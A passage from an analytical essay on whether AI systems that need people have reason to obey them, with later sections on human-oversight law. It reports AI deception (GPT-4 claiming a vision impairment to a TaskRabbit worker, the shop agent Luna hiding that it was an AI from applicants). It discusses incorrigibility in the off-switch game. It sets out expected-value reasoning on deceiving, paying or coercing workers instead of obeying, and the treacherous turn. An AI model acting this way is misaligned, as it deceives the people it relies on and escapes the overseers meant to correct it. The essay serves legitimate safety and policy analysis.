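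Competition is another obstacle. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, to join METR, which independently evaluates AI systems. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind would do it too much harm. If he is right, researchers who win a concession from one company may mostly help its rivals. An outside evaluator can put pressure on several companies at once. METR can influence the companies but has no authority over them, because it has no legal right to block a release.

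People who speak out after leaving can also expect attacks. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes a wave of online criticism of former employees and others who warn about AI, and argues that industry insiders and political groups helped spread it. Johnston opposes those groups, but acknowledges that organisations warning about AI are well funded too.

Researchers who want to use their bargaining power may not have long to do it. Benton writes that the companies are racing to build AI systems that can improve themselves. If the companies succeed, they will probably need fewer human researchers, and a threat to leave will matter less.

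### Gradual disempowerment

Whole populations could lose bargaining power in the same way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to keep them going. Citizens influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because a state that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated.

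In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies need people as workers and customers, and people can afford to be customers mainly because they work. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach ordinary households, and companies would have less reason to produce what those households want. Strikes would also lose their force. A company could use AI systems to build something its engineers found repugnant.

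States have depended on people for taxes, administration and military service. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. They compare a future state funded by AI profits with today's rentier states, which get much of their revenue from resources like oil and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated security forces would remove that limit on the dictator's power.

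None of this requires an AI system to seek power or disobey its instructions. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI may be acting sensibly, and so may a government that automates its tax office. But Kulveit and colleagues conclude that many such decisions together could eventually leave people unable to influence the systems they live under, perhaps permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another, for example by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income, could shift the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. By Emerson's rule, the government would gain power over them just when they needed it most. Companies could also spend their profits lobbying against the tax, much as tobacco companies used their money to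 influence laws and public opinion.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario leaves out collective action and conflict. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but ignore feedback that could slow it down, so society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can choose to walk through or not. People who expect to lose their jobs or rights may organise long before AI can replace them.

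The Hollywood strike supports Jedlička's objection, because the writers won limits on AI while the studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and regulation, so they do not assume that nobody will resist. They worry that resistance will weaken as AI replaces more of the people involved. Both views could be right if people can resist now, but only for a limited time.

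The theory also has difficulty explaining why democracies already protect many people whose work they do not need. Retired people do little paid work, but in many countries they have considerable political influence and good pensions. They can vote, and younger people support pensions partly because they expect to receive them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people benefit from institutions that still depend on everyone else's work. No country has yet tested what would happen if hardly anyone's work was needed.

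Norway, which found large oil reserves in 1969, is often cited as an exception to the pattern of rentier states. It was already a stable democracy, and its citizens kept control of the government and the oil money. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a large new source of income if they exist before the money arrives. But Norway still needed its people to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, so it offers only limited evidence about a state that could do without them.

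## Would an AI system that needs people have a reason to obey them?

A few AI systems already give instructions to people they cannot operate without. If needing people were enough to make a system obey them, these systems would defer to their workers. In the best-documented case, the system instead directed the workers and took its own instructions from the company that had set it up.

### Andon Market

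Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and left the rest to Luna, an agent that runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna received $100,000, a company card and internet access, and was told to open a store and make a profit. It chose the stock, prices and opening hours. In a post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs explained that Luna hired people because it could not paint walls or prevent theft. Gig workers fitted out the shop, and employees Luna had interviewed by phone began running it in April 2026.

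Luna also wrote the staff handbook. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but did nothing that affected the employee's contract, because it had lost track of its own rule.

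Andon Labs staff eventually intervened, telling Luna to search its memory for the rule and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first proposed a formal warning. A staff member pointed out that the employee had already received warnings, and after further prompting Luna recommended dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had advised that a person tell the employee in conversation.

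Andon Labs announced this in August as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. Fortune (2026) reported that its co-founder Lukas Petersson has described its businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but the dismissal does not fit that description. Andon Labs raised the question, supplied a missing fact and kept prompting after Luna had given a milder answer. It was also the legal employer, and Petersson said it would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical. Luna had a delegated right to run the shop from day to day, but Andon Labs had final authority over who worked there, and the employee would have kept the job if the company had rejected Luna's recommendation.

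The company later replayed the episode with other models and reported that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have hesitated. If the replays included the same prompts, they show that advanced models will agree to a dismissal when their operator strongly hints at one, but not whether any of the models would have raised the matter unprompted.

The shop could not open until somebody arrived to open it, which gave the employee who arrived late some room to ignore Luna. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes a trip to buy snacks on the company card, which Luna approved and then forbade, but the employee went anyway. On another occasion Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. Luna could send messages but could not physically keep the employee there. The employee's freedom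 ended when Andon Labs took an interest. Luna's leniency is also poor evidence that the employee had bargaining power, because Luna had forgotten the rule it was failing to enforce.

The limits on the staff's authority were clearer in June, when two doctors tried to buy two mugs. Customers order by telephoning Luna, which was offline. The mugs were in the shop, but the employee on duty could not take cash or a card because nobody had authorised the staff to do so. The sale took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

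Andon Labs guarantees its employees' pay and wrote in its launch post that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." It added "For now", and predicted that people would eventually be unable to stay in the loop. Another employer could already let an agent's decisions take effect without human review. Its shop would need just as many workers, but they would have less protection.

### RentAHuman

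Andon Labs chose to put an agent in charge of a few employees, while RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, is meant to let any AI agent hire people for tasks it cannot do itself. Within two weeks, the site reported 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February and found far less work than one would expect for that many workers.

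| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Workers registered, according to the site | 539,000 |
| Places for workers in the 303 tasks | 12,049 |
| Places filled | Roughly 100 to 300 |
| Tasks marked as completed | 37 |
| Completed tasks with at least one place filled | 2 |

The number of filled places is a range because the study's figures conflict. One table gives a rate of 0.8%, or about 100 places, while the text counts 295. The text describes these as 295 filled or partly filled tasks, or 97.4% of the total, but they must be places, because it attributes 194 of them to only nine tasks. By either count, more than 97% of the places were empty.

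The count of two completed tasks with a filled place may still understate the work people did. One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof. The client never accepted the application or paid, and a client that gets what it wants from applicants doesn't need to hire any of them.

It is also unclear how many of the clients were AI agents. Of the 303 tasks, 99 came through channels built for software, and some accounts posted about every 30 seconds. The rest came through the ordinary website, which programs can use too. Because a person can also post through a software channel, the researchers treat these figures as evidence of automation, not proof of an AI acting alone. Workers could not tell either, because the site labelled the client as human in 300 of the tasks.

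When they collected the data, the site was two weeks old and had about 45 registered workers for every available place. It may have become busier since. By the same reasoning that left each of the nine labellers with almost nothing, an agent that needed a person for a task had no reason to give any particular person a say in it.

### The off-switch game

Luna and the agents on RentAHuman needed people to do physical work. Some AI researchers hope that a machine would defer to people for another reason: people know what they want and the machine does not. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell set out this idea mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

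In the game, a machine's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is uncertain whether a particular action would benefit them. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the machine manages a shop and is considering signing a supply contract. The contract is worth +10 to the owner with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. Switching the machine off is worth 0. The owner usually knows whether the contract is good or bad, but makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case.

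If the machine signs without asking, the expected value is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

If it defers, the owner lets a good contract through with probability 1 − e and a bad one through with probability e. Everything else comes to 0, so the expected value is

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Deferring is better than acting when p − e is greater than 2p − 1, which means when the error rate e is less than 1 − p, the probability the machine assigns to being wrong.

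| Chance that the contract is good | Value of acting | Deferring to an owner who never errs | Deferring to an owner who errs 5% of the time | Highest error rate the machine tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

If the machine thinks the contract is more likely bad than good, it will not sign without asking. It then chooses between deferring and switching itself off, and defers if e is less than p.

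If the owner never errs, the machine can safely defer however confident it is, because the owner blocks only bad contracts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result that a machine uncertain about what a perfectly rational human wants never does worse by keeping that human able to switch it off, and does better if there is some chance that the human would. They also studied people who make mistakes, assuming that such people err more often when little is at stake. The fixed error rate used here is simpler, but it leads to the same trade-off between the machine's doubt and the human's reliability.

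The last row of the table shows how deference breaks down. Suppose the owner errs 5% of the time and presses the switch. If the machine was 60% sure beforehand that the contract was good, its confidence falls to 7%. If it was 99% sure, its confidence falls only to 84%, so it would judge about five out of six such orders to be mistakes. It would then expect to serve the owner better by signing before anyone could object.

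The human in this game therefore has only an expert's authority, like a doctor giving a diagnosis. The machine stops because the order is evidence that the action is bad. If it is confident that the order is wrong, it has no reason to obey, unlike the colleagues of the bank's risk officer.

### Fully updated deference

In the game, the machine has less reason to defer to people as it learns from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to consult them. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them, it has a best estimate of what they want and no further reason to let them stop it.

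The change can come quickly. Suppose the shop's machine is 60% sure that a contract is good, asks the owner, who errs 5% of the time, and gets approval. Its confidence rises to 0.57/0.59, or about 97%. The next month it considers an identical contract. It would now defer only to someone who errs less than 3.4% of the time, so it signs without asking the owner. In this simple model, one approval ends deference whenever the machine already considered the action more likely good than bad.

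Real decisions are rarely identical, so a real machine would have more reasons to ask again. Still, it is often sensible to stop asking, since an owner would not want a human manager to seek permission for the same order of candles every month. This becomes a problem when the machine has learned the wrong thing. The owner may have approved the first contract by mistake, or prices may have changed without the machine detecting it. An owner with authority could still cancel the second contract, but a machine that needed the owner only for information would have no further reason to consult them.

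Yudkowsky's objection also applies before the machine has finished learning. It needs information from people, but it can often get that without obeying them. It could read their messages, watch what they buy or run a survey. If these sources predict the owner's verdict well enough, the machine gains nothing by leaving the switch within reach.

### When the machine has the wrong model

A machine can also stop deferring without having learned anything. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader theory behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a machine tries to serve a human's goals, which only the human knows, and infers them from what the human does. Carey constructed cases in which the programmers had wrongly described what the human might want, and the machine lost its reason to follow an order to shut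 down.

For example, suppose the programmers of the shop's machine tell it that the owner wants either profit or as many visitors as possible. The machine plans to keep the shop open until midnight, which would serve both goals. The owner orders it to stop because the noise would keep the neighbours awake. But the machine's model gives zero probability to an owner who cares about the neighbours. Late opening is good under both goals, so p is 100% and the error rate the machine tolerates is zero. It therefore has to treat the order as a mistake. A hundred more orders would not change this, because Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for updating beliefs, can never raise a probability that starts at zero.

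Carey's result matters because the owner most needs an off switch when the programmers have described human goals badly, and the machine may then have no reason to obey it. A machine given a correct description would mostly do the right thing anyway. Carey therefore argued for systems that follow shutdown orders under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, carefully checked part of the program works properly, even if the machine is otherwise wrong about human goals.

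Russell and his colleagues have several replies, one of which is that perfect obedience would be a bad aim. For example, a self-driving car carrying a small child should not let the child switch it off on a motorway. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell proved that when people sometimes give orders that go against their own preferences, a robot that works out what they really want can do better for them than one that follows every order. On this view, the machine is not defective when it overrules an unreliable person, because it is doing what the person would have wanted.

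Russell also accepts that a machine would be dangerous if it were certain and wrong. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recommends that machines start with very broad uncertainty, so that they never rule out the preferences people actually have. If the shop's machine had kept a small probability for "the owner cares about something I haven't thought of", each order to close early would have raised that probability. A machine that always saw at least a 5% chance that its plans were wrong would keep deferring to anyone who erred less than 5% of the time.

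A further reply comes from Milli and colleagues, who suggested that a robot should begin by obeying and track how often it would have overruled the human. If it would have done so often, its model of what people want is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. The owner's repeated orders to close early would then count against the machine's model, whereas under the plain theory they counted only against the owner.

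These replies answer Carey's examples better than they answer Yudkowsky. Broad uncertainty keeps a machine asking for longer, and a record of disagreements can help it discover that its programmers forgot the neighbours. But someone has to decide how broad the uncertainty should be and how many disagreements are too many, and a mistake in either decision could cause the same failure. A machine that learns people's preferences accurately will also become less and less uncertain, unless its designers force it to be more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Designers who do that are asking it to obey for some reason other than what it can learn, which is much closer to giving people authority.

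In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when the model is confident in its own reasoning. Whether the model follows this rule depends on how well training instils it. The off-switch game cannot predict what current language models will do, because they do not use a formula to calculate the value of deferring. It shows what would follow if a machine's only reason for accepting correction were that people are well informed.

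### Power stations and factories

Even an AI system that had learned everything it needed from people would still depend on them to keep it running. People operate the power stations that supply its data centres, repair the cooling pumps, mine the metals and make the replacement chips. A common argument concludes from this that AI cannot seriously harm humanity for now. A system that killed or disabled these people would soon stop working, the argument goes, so a system that aimed to keep working would not attack them.

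An AI system does need people, who maintain the power grid and make the chips it runs on. Operators have to balance supply and demand on a power grid from second to second, and storms and worn parts keep repair crews busy all year. The most advanced chips require lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, each with more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. No AI system could maintain all this without people to carry out its instructions.

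A system that needs people to supply its electricity has a reason to keep them working, but obeying them is only one way to do that. Suppose the system values its continued operation at 100. If it obeyed people, it would lose 30 because they would forbid some of what it is trying to do, leaving it with 70. If it could pay them to keep the power on and lose only 10 by doing so, it would have 90 left. If it deceived them and they switched it off whenever they found out, a 10% chance of discovery would also leave it with 90 on average. Obedience would be better than deception only if the chance of discovery rose above 30%, and better than payment only if people refused to work for wages alone and insisted on deciding what the system does.

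Trade is the most ordinary of these methods. The people who keep a data centre running already do so for wages, and few of them ask what the computers are calculating. If the staff of a power station refused to work in order to cut off an AI system, hospitals and homes would lose electricity too. To avoid this, they would need a way to disconnect the data centre alone, and a reason to use it.

Luna's hiring shows how needing people can lead to concealment. Luna needed staff, but it did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. According to The Next Web, it explained that saying so in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". OpenAI described a more direct case in its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). During a safety test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the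 worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The test shows that a model that needs a person's help can lie to that person to get it. Researchers were helping to run the test, so it is not evidence that GPT-4 could have recruited anyone alone.

A system might not even have to lie if it divided the work into small enough pieces. Mehta and Deshkumar found tasks on RentAHuman that involved delivering an item to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time, or phoning a public library and sending the answers to a web address that software would read. Workers saw a description of the task but not its purpose. Such jobs may be harmless, but a worker who does not know what a delivery is for cannot refuse it for being part of a dangerous plan.

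Coercion can also keep needed people at work. By the late eighteenth century, the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had about half a million enslaved people, who greatly outnumbered the colonists. The sugar plantations would have produced nothing without their labour. The planters responded to this dependence with extreme violence and gave the enslaved people no say in how the colony was run. An AI system would not have its own soldiers or overseers, but it could coerce people by threatening to release their private messages or shut down a hospital's computers, or by working through a government that did have soldiers.

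### What the argument can still establish

Saint-Domingue also gives some support to the argument from dependence. Enslaved people there revolted in 1791 and had ended French rule by 1804. Coercing people whose work is complicated, spread out and hard to supervise takes great effort and may fail. A system that depended on engineers in dozens of countries would have to keep all the important ones working for years. Any of them might notice something wrong, refuse to work, sabotage the equipment or warn others. Deceiving one TaskRabbit worker for five minutes is much easier than deceiving the staff of the world's power grids and chip factories until the system no longer needs them.

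The defensible version of the claim is fairly narrow. A system that plans ahead, wants to keep operating and understands how much it depends on people has a strong reason not to destroy the workforce that maintains it, and a reason not to provoke people into cutting its power. While the dependence lasts, a sudden attempt to kill everyone is therefore unlikely to serve its purposes. Its dependence also gives people time to discover what it is doing, and a physical means of stopping it if they agree to use it.

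An AI system's need for people would not protect everyone equally. The International Energy Agency counted about 76 million people working in energy in 2024, or roughly 1% of the world's population. They in turn need farmers, doctors, teachers and many others, so an AI system would rely on far more people than that, but not on everyone. It would need enough people with the right skills, but it could do without any particular person and perhaps without whole countries. A pandemic or a war that spared most of the essential workers could kill an enormous number of people without shutting down the data centres.

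The claim also does not cover a system that is indifferent to its own survival. An agent that pursued a goal for only one afternoon might accept a blackout the following week. Another agent might misjudge how much the grid relies on people, just as Luna misjudged how many toilet seat covers a staff bathroom needed and ordered 1,000. A person could also use AI to make a weapon and do great harm, regardless of what the AI system had reason to want.

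### How robots would change this

Andon Labs wrote in its launch post that Luna had to hire people because "general-purpose robotics isn’t quite there yet". About 4.7 million industrial robots were operating in factories in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most of them repeat a few movements in a space that engineers have arranged around them. Repairing a power line after a storm, or finding out why a pump makes an odd noise, requires a machine that can cope with places and faults nobody planned for.

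AI systems would depend physically on people until robots could do every indispensable job, including mining, making chips, generating power, and building and repairing more robots. Replacing 95% of the workers would not end this dependence if the other 5% did essential work that no robot could do. Those remaining workers might become more powerful, as the labellers did in the bargaining example when there were only two of them. The only specialist who could service a lithography machine would be in a very strong position to ask for a say in how the chips were used.

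On the other hand, a small group is easier to pay, deceive or threaten than a large one. In the example with the value of 100, it might cost 10 to satisfy a whole workforce but much less to make a few hundred specialists rich. A small group would also find it harder to keep its position, because any company or AI system that depended on it would have a strong reason to build a robot to do its work.

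People would probably build those robots whether or not any AI system wanted them to, because companies want cheaper labour and armies want fewer casualties. According to the theory of gradual disempowerment, many such decisions could together leave people without leverage even if every machine obeyed its owner. The argument from physical dependence gives no reason to doubt this, because it assumes that the dependence continues.

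An AI system's need for people also makes it harder to judge the system by its behaviour. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak because cooperation serves its plans, then stops once it is strong enough to succeed without it. As long as a system needs people, for example to run power stations, it would behave in much the same way whether it cooperated out of need or had accepted their authority. Even after years of good behaviour during that time, its owners could not tell which was the case without other evidence about how the system reaches its decisions.

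## Does the law ask for a human presence or for human authority?

A company or an AI system can depend on people without having a reason to obey them. Any authority those people have must come from another source, possibly the law. Several laws now require that a person take part in automated decisions or be able to step in.

If the bank could comply with such a law by employing its clerk, who has to click "approve" and cannot change the result, the law requires only a human presence. It requires human authority if the bank would have to let her change the result. By this test, the main European rules mostly require authority, but they differ in who must have it, and only one of them protects that person's job.

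### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

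Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement keeps a decision from being "solely" automated only if it comes from someone who has the "authority and competence to change the decision" and considers all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a computer's result without any actual influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. The clerk therefore fails the test. The authorities rejected the literal reading of "solely", under which the bank could argue that its decisions are only partly automated because no loan goes out without her. Their guidelines do not bind courts, however.

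The rule also gives companies a reason to add a reviewer. Once a person with real authority decides each case, Article 22 no longer applies, and applicants lose its specific right to contest the decision. This is fair if the reviewer reads the files, but an applicant sees only the refusal and cannot tell whether anyone read her file.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In a German case, the company that calculated a score and the company that used it each had a reason not to explain it. SCHUFA, a credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. According to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and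 that its customers made the decisions.

The German court hearing her case saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice closed the gap. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* summarises the ruling as holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's account that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

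The ruling goes further than the guidelines. A loan officer might be free to lend to someone with a poor score, but if she almost never did so, SCHUFA's score would still count as the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real rather than formal authority. It did not say how much reliance is too much, so lawyers could argue either way about a bank that followed the score in 81 of every 100 cases. The ruling also places duties only on the agency that calculates the score and leaves the loan officer's job unchanged.

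### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered a case involving Uber, which said people reviewed its decisions. Uber had sent four drivers messages saying that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the messages described what the driver had supposedly done, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

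Uber replied that its software only signalled possible fraud, and that a risk team in Krakow then investigated each case by hand. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the appeal court rejected it, finding that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than a symbolic act. The court had no examples or figures on what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block. Evidence that the team regularly cleared drivers whom the software suspected would have made Uber's defence much stronger.

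The court expected Uber to prove that its reviewers influenced the decisions. Placing the burden of proof on Uber makes the legal test usable, because a driver in London cannot find out how long a reviewer in Krakow looked at his file.

On the same day, the court ruled on similar claims against Ola, another ride-hailing company. IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings* explains that drivers won access to their personal data and to meaningful information about the logic behind systems for matching, fraud detection and pricing. The companies could not cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining a decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

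The drivers then had trouble getting the explanations. According to a drivers' union, a court later found that Uber had not complied with the order for two drivers, and Uber had to pay €584,000 in penalties (*ADCU's Uber ordered to pay €584 000 in penalties for failure to comply*).

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million under Article 22 and the rules on informing people. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped these practices and appealed the fine.

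Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, told reporters that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The Amsterdam ruling shows that Uber could have had a person click on every suspension and still have broken the law.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* notes that an early draft by the member states left the change out. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 but still have to settle the package with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

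### The AI Act

The GDPR regulates decisions about people, while the EU's AI Act regulates the systems that help to make them. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that judge whether people are creditworthy, so the bank's lending model would be covered. Article 14 is addressed to whoever builds such a system. It must let the people who oversee it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

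- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need.

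The builder of the bank's software could satisfy Article 14 even if the clerk never refused a loan, because the software would let her refuse and only her instructions stop her. If the bank named her as its overseer, it would break Article 26, because she has no authority. But the bank could name the risk officer instead, without changing the clerk's role. The Act requires somebody to have authority over the system, but that generally doesn't have to be the person who handles each case.

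An exception covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each confirmed it, though EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by their use, such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

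### Can anyone test for compliance?

Researchers disagree about whether companies can meet these rules and how a regulator would know. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, because awareness is hard to enforce and the bias often comes from task design or working conditions, which the software's developer may not control. The experiment in which doctors trained in AI still followed wrong recommendations supports their doubt.

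*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), by Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum, compares two ways of checking compliance. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that the bank's system has a stop button and that the risk officer has completed a course. This takes few resources, but it would not show whether she ever catches a fault. Alternatively, the inspector could run an experiment, slipping bad loans into the system and counting how many the officer notices. This would be far more informative, but it takes many more resources, and the result might no longer hold after the bank updated the model or doubled the officer's workload.

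The rules have content even though they are hard to test. Courts regularly apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", and technical standards are supposed to fill in the details of the AI Act. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to intervene, not that they catch every error. The greater danger is that regulators will settle for the checklist. A bank could then pass every inspection even if its overseer had authority in her job description but not in practice.

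### The right to overrule without losing one's job

Unlike Article 22 and the AI Act, the European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with reviewers who have the right to overrule the software but fear for their jobs, as naviHealth's staff said they did. It covers people who find work through apps and websites, such as drivers and couriers, and regulates the software that manages them.

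Under Article 10, a platform must employ enough people to oversee automated decisions about its workers. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority for the job, "including for overriding automated decisions". The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing that job. If a platform set a target like naviHealth's and punished reviewers who missed it, the reviewers would have grounds to sue under this article.

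The same article states that any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". This sentence does not mention authority. It would be safer if it repeated that requirement, because a platform might otherwise claim that a clerk's click is enough. That argument is weak, since a person who has to click does not take a decision in any ordinary sense, and judges could borrow the Amsterdam court's reasoning.

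Workers can also demand an explanation and a review under Article 11. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. The deadline for correction can therefore pass before the platform has to reply. This happens if a driver complains five days after the decision and the platform takes its full two weeks to answer.

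Every two years, platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and they must involve workers' representatives. The law firm Ogletree Deakins lists this among the ways the directive goes further than the AI Act. Breaking these rules can lead to fines as high as those under the GDPR.

Mistaken suspensions seem to be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. Workers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but even a much lower rate would leave reviewers with many mistakes to correct.

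The directive takes effect only when each country writes it into national law, and all but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Haász (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of it. Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Where the national law is missing, a worker generally cannot use the directive in court against a private company, though Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

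Some data labellers will benefit too, because the directive covers online work as long as people do it inside the EU. If software suspended a labeller in Berlin, she could insist on a human decision once Germany has passed its law, but a labeller in Nairobi could not. Neither would gain a say in how the models they train behave, since the directive concerns decisions about workers and not the products of their work.

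A wider treaty may eventually help workers elsewhere. In June 2026, the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted its first convention on decent work in the platform economy. It binds only the countries that ratify it. Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify it.

### California's definition

California's definition of human involvement requires authority over the decision. The state's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, approved in September 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement on matters such as jobs, housing and health care. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

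As in Europe, a company with a genuine reviewer escapes most of the duties, such as offering people a way to opt out. But this regulation itself requires the reviewer to have authority, whereas in Europe the requirement is in the guidelines on Article 22, which a company can still argue are not binding.

| Rule | Could a company comply by relying on someone like the clerk? | Does the rule itself protect a reviewer from dismissal? |
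|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, according to the regulators' guidelines | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The builder could, if the software lets her refuse | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | No, but it could name someone else as overseer and keep her | No |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | No, though the sentence on suspensions says only "a human being" | Yes |
| California's privacy regulations | No | No |

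### Having authority and using it

A legal right to overrule a machine may change little if the person who has it does not feel able to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), lists "human operators possess the authority to decide" among common but wrong assumptions. Operators may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. They may also feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles complicated data.

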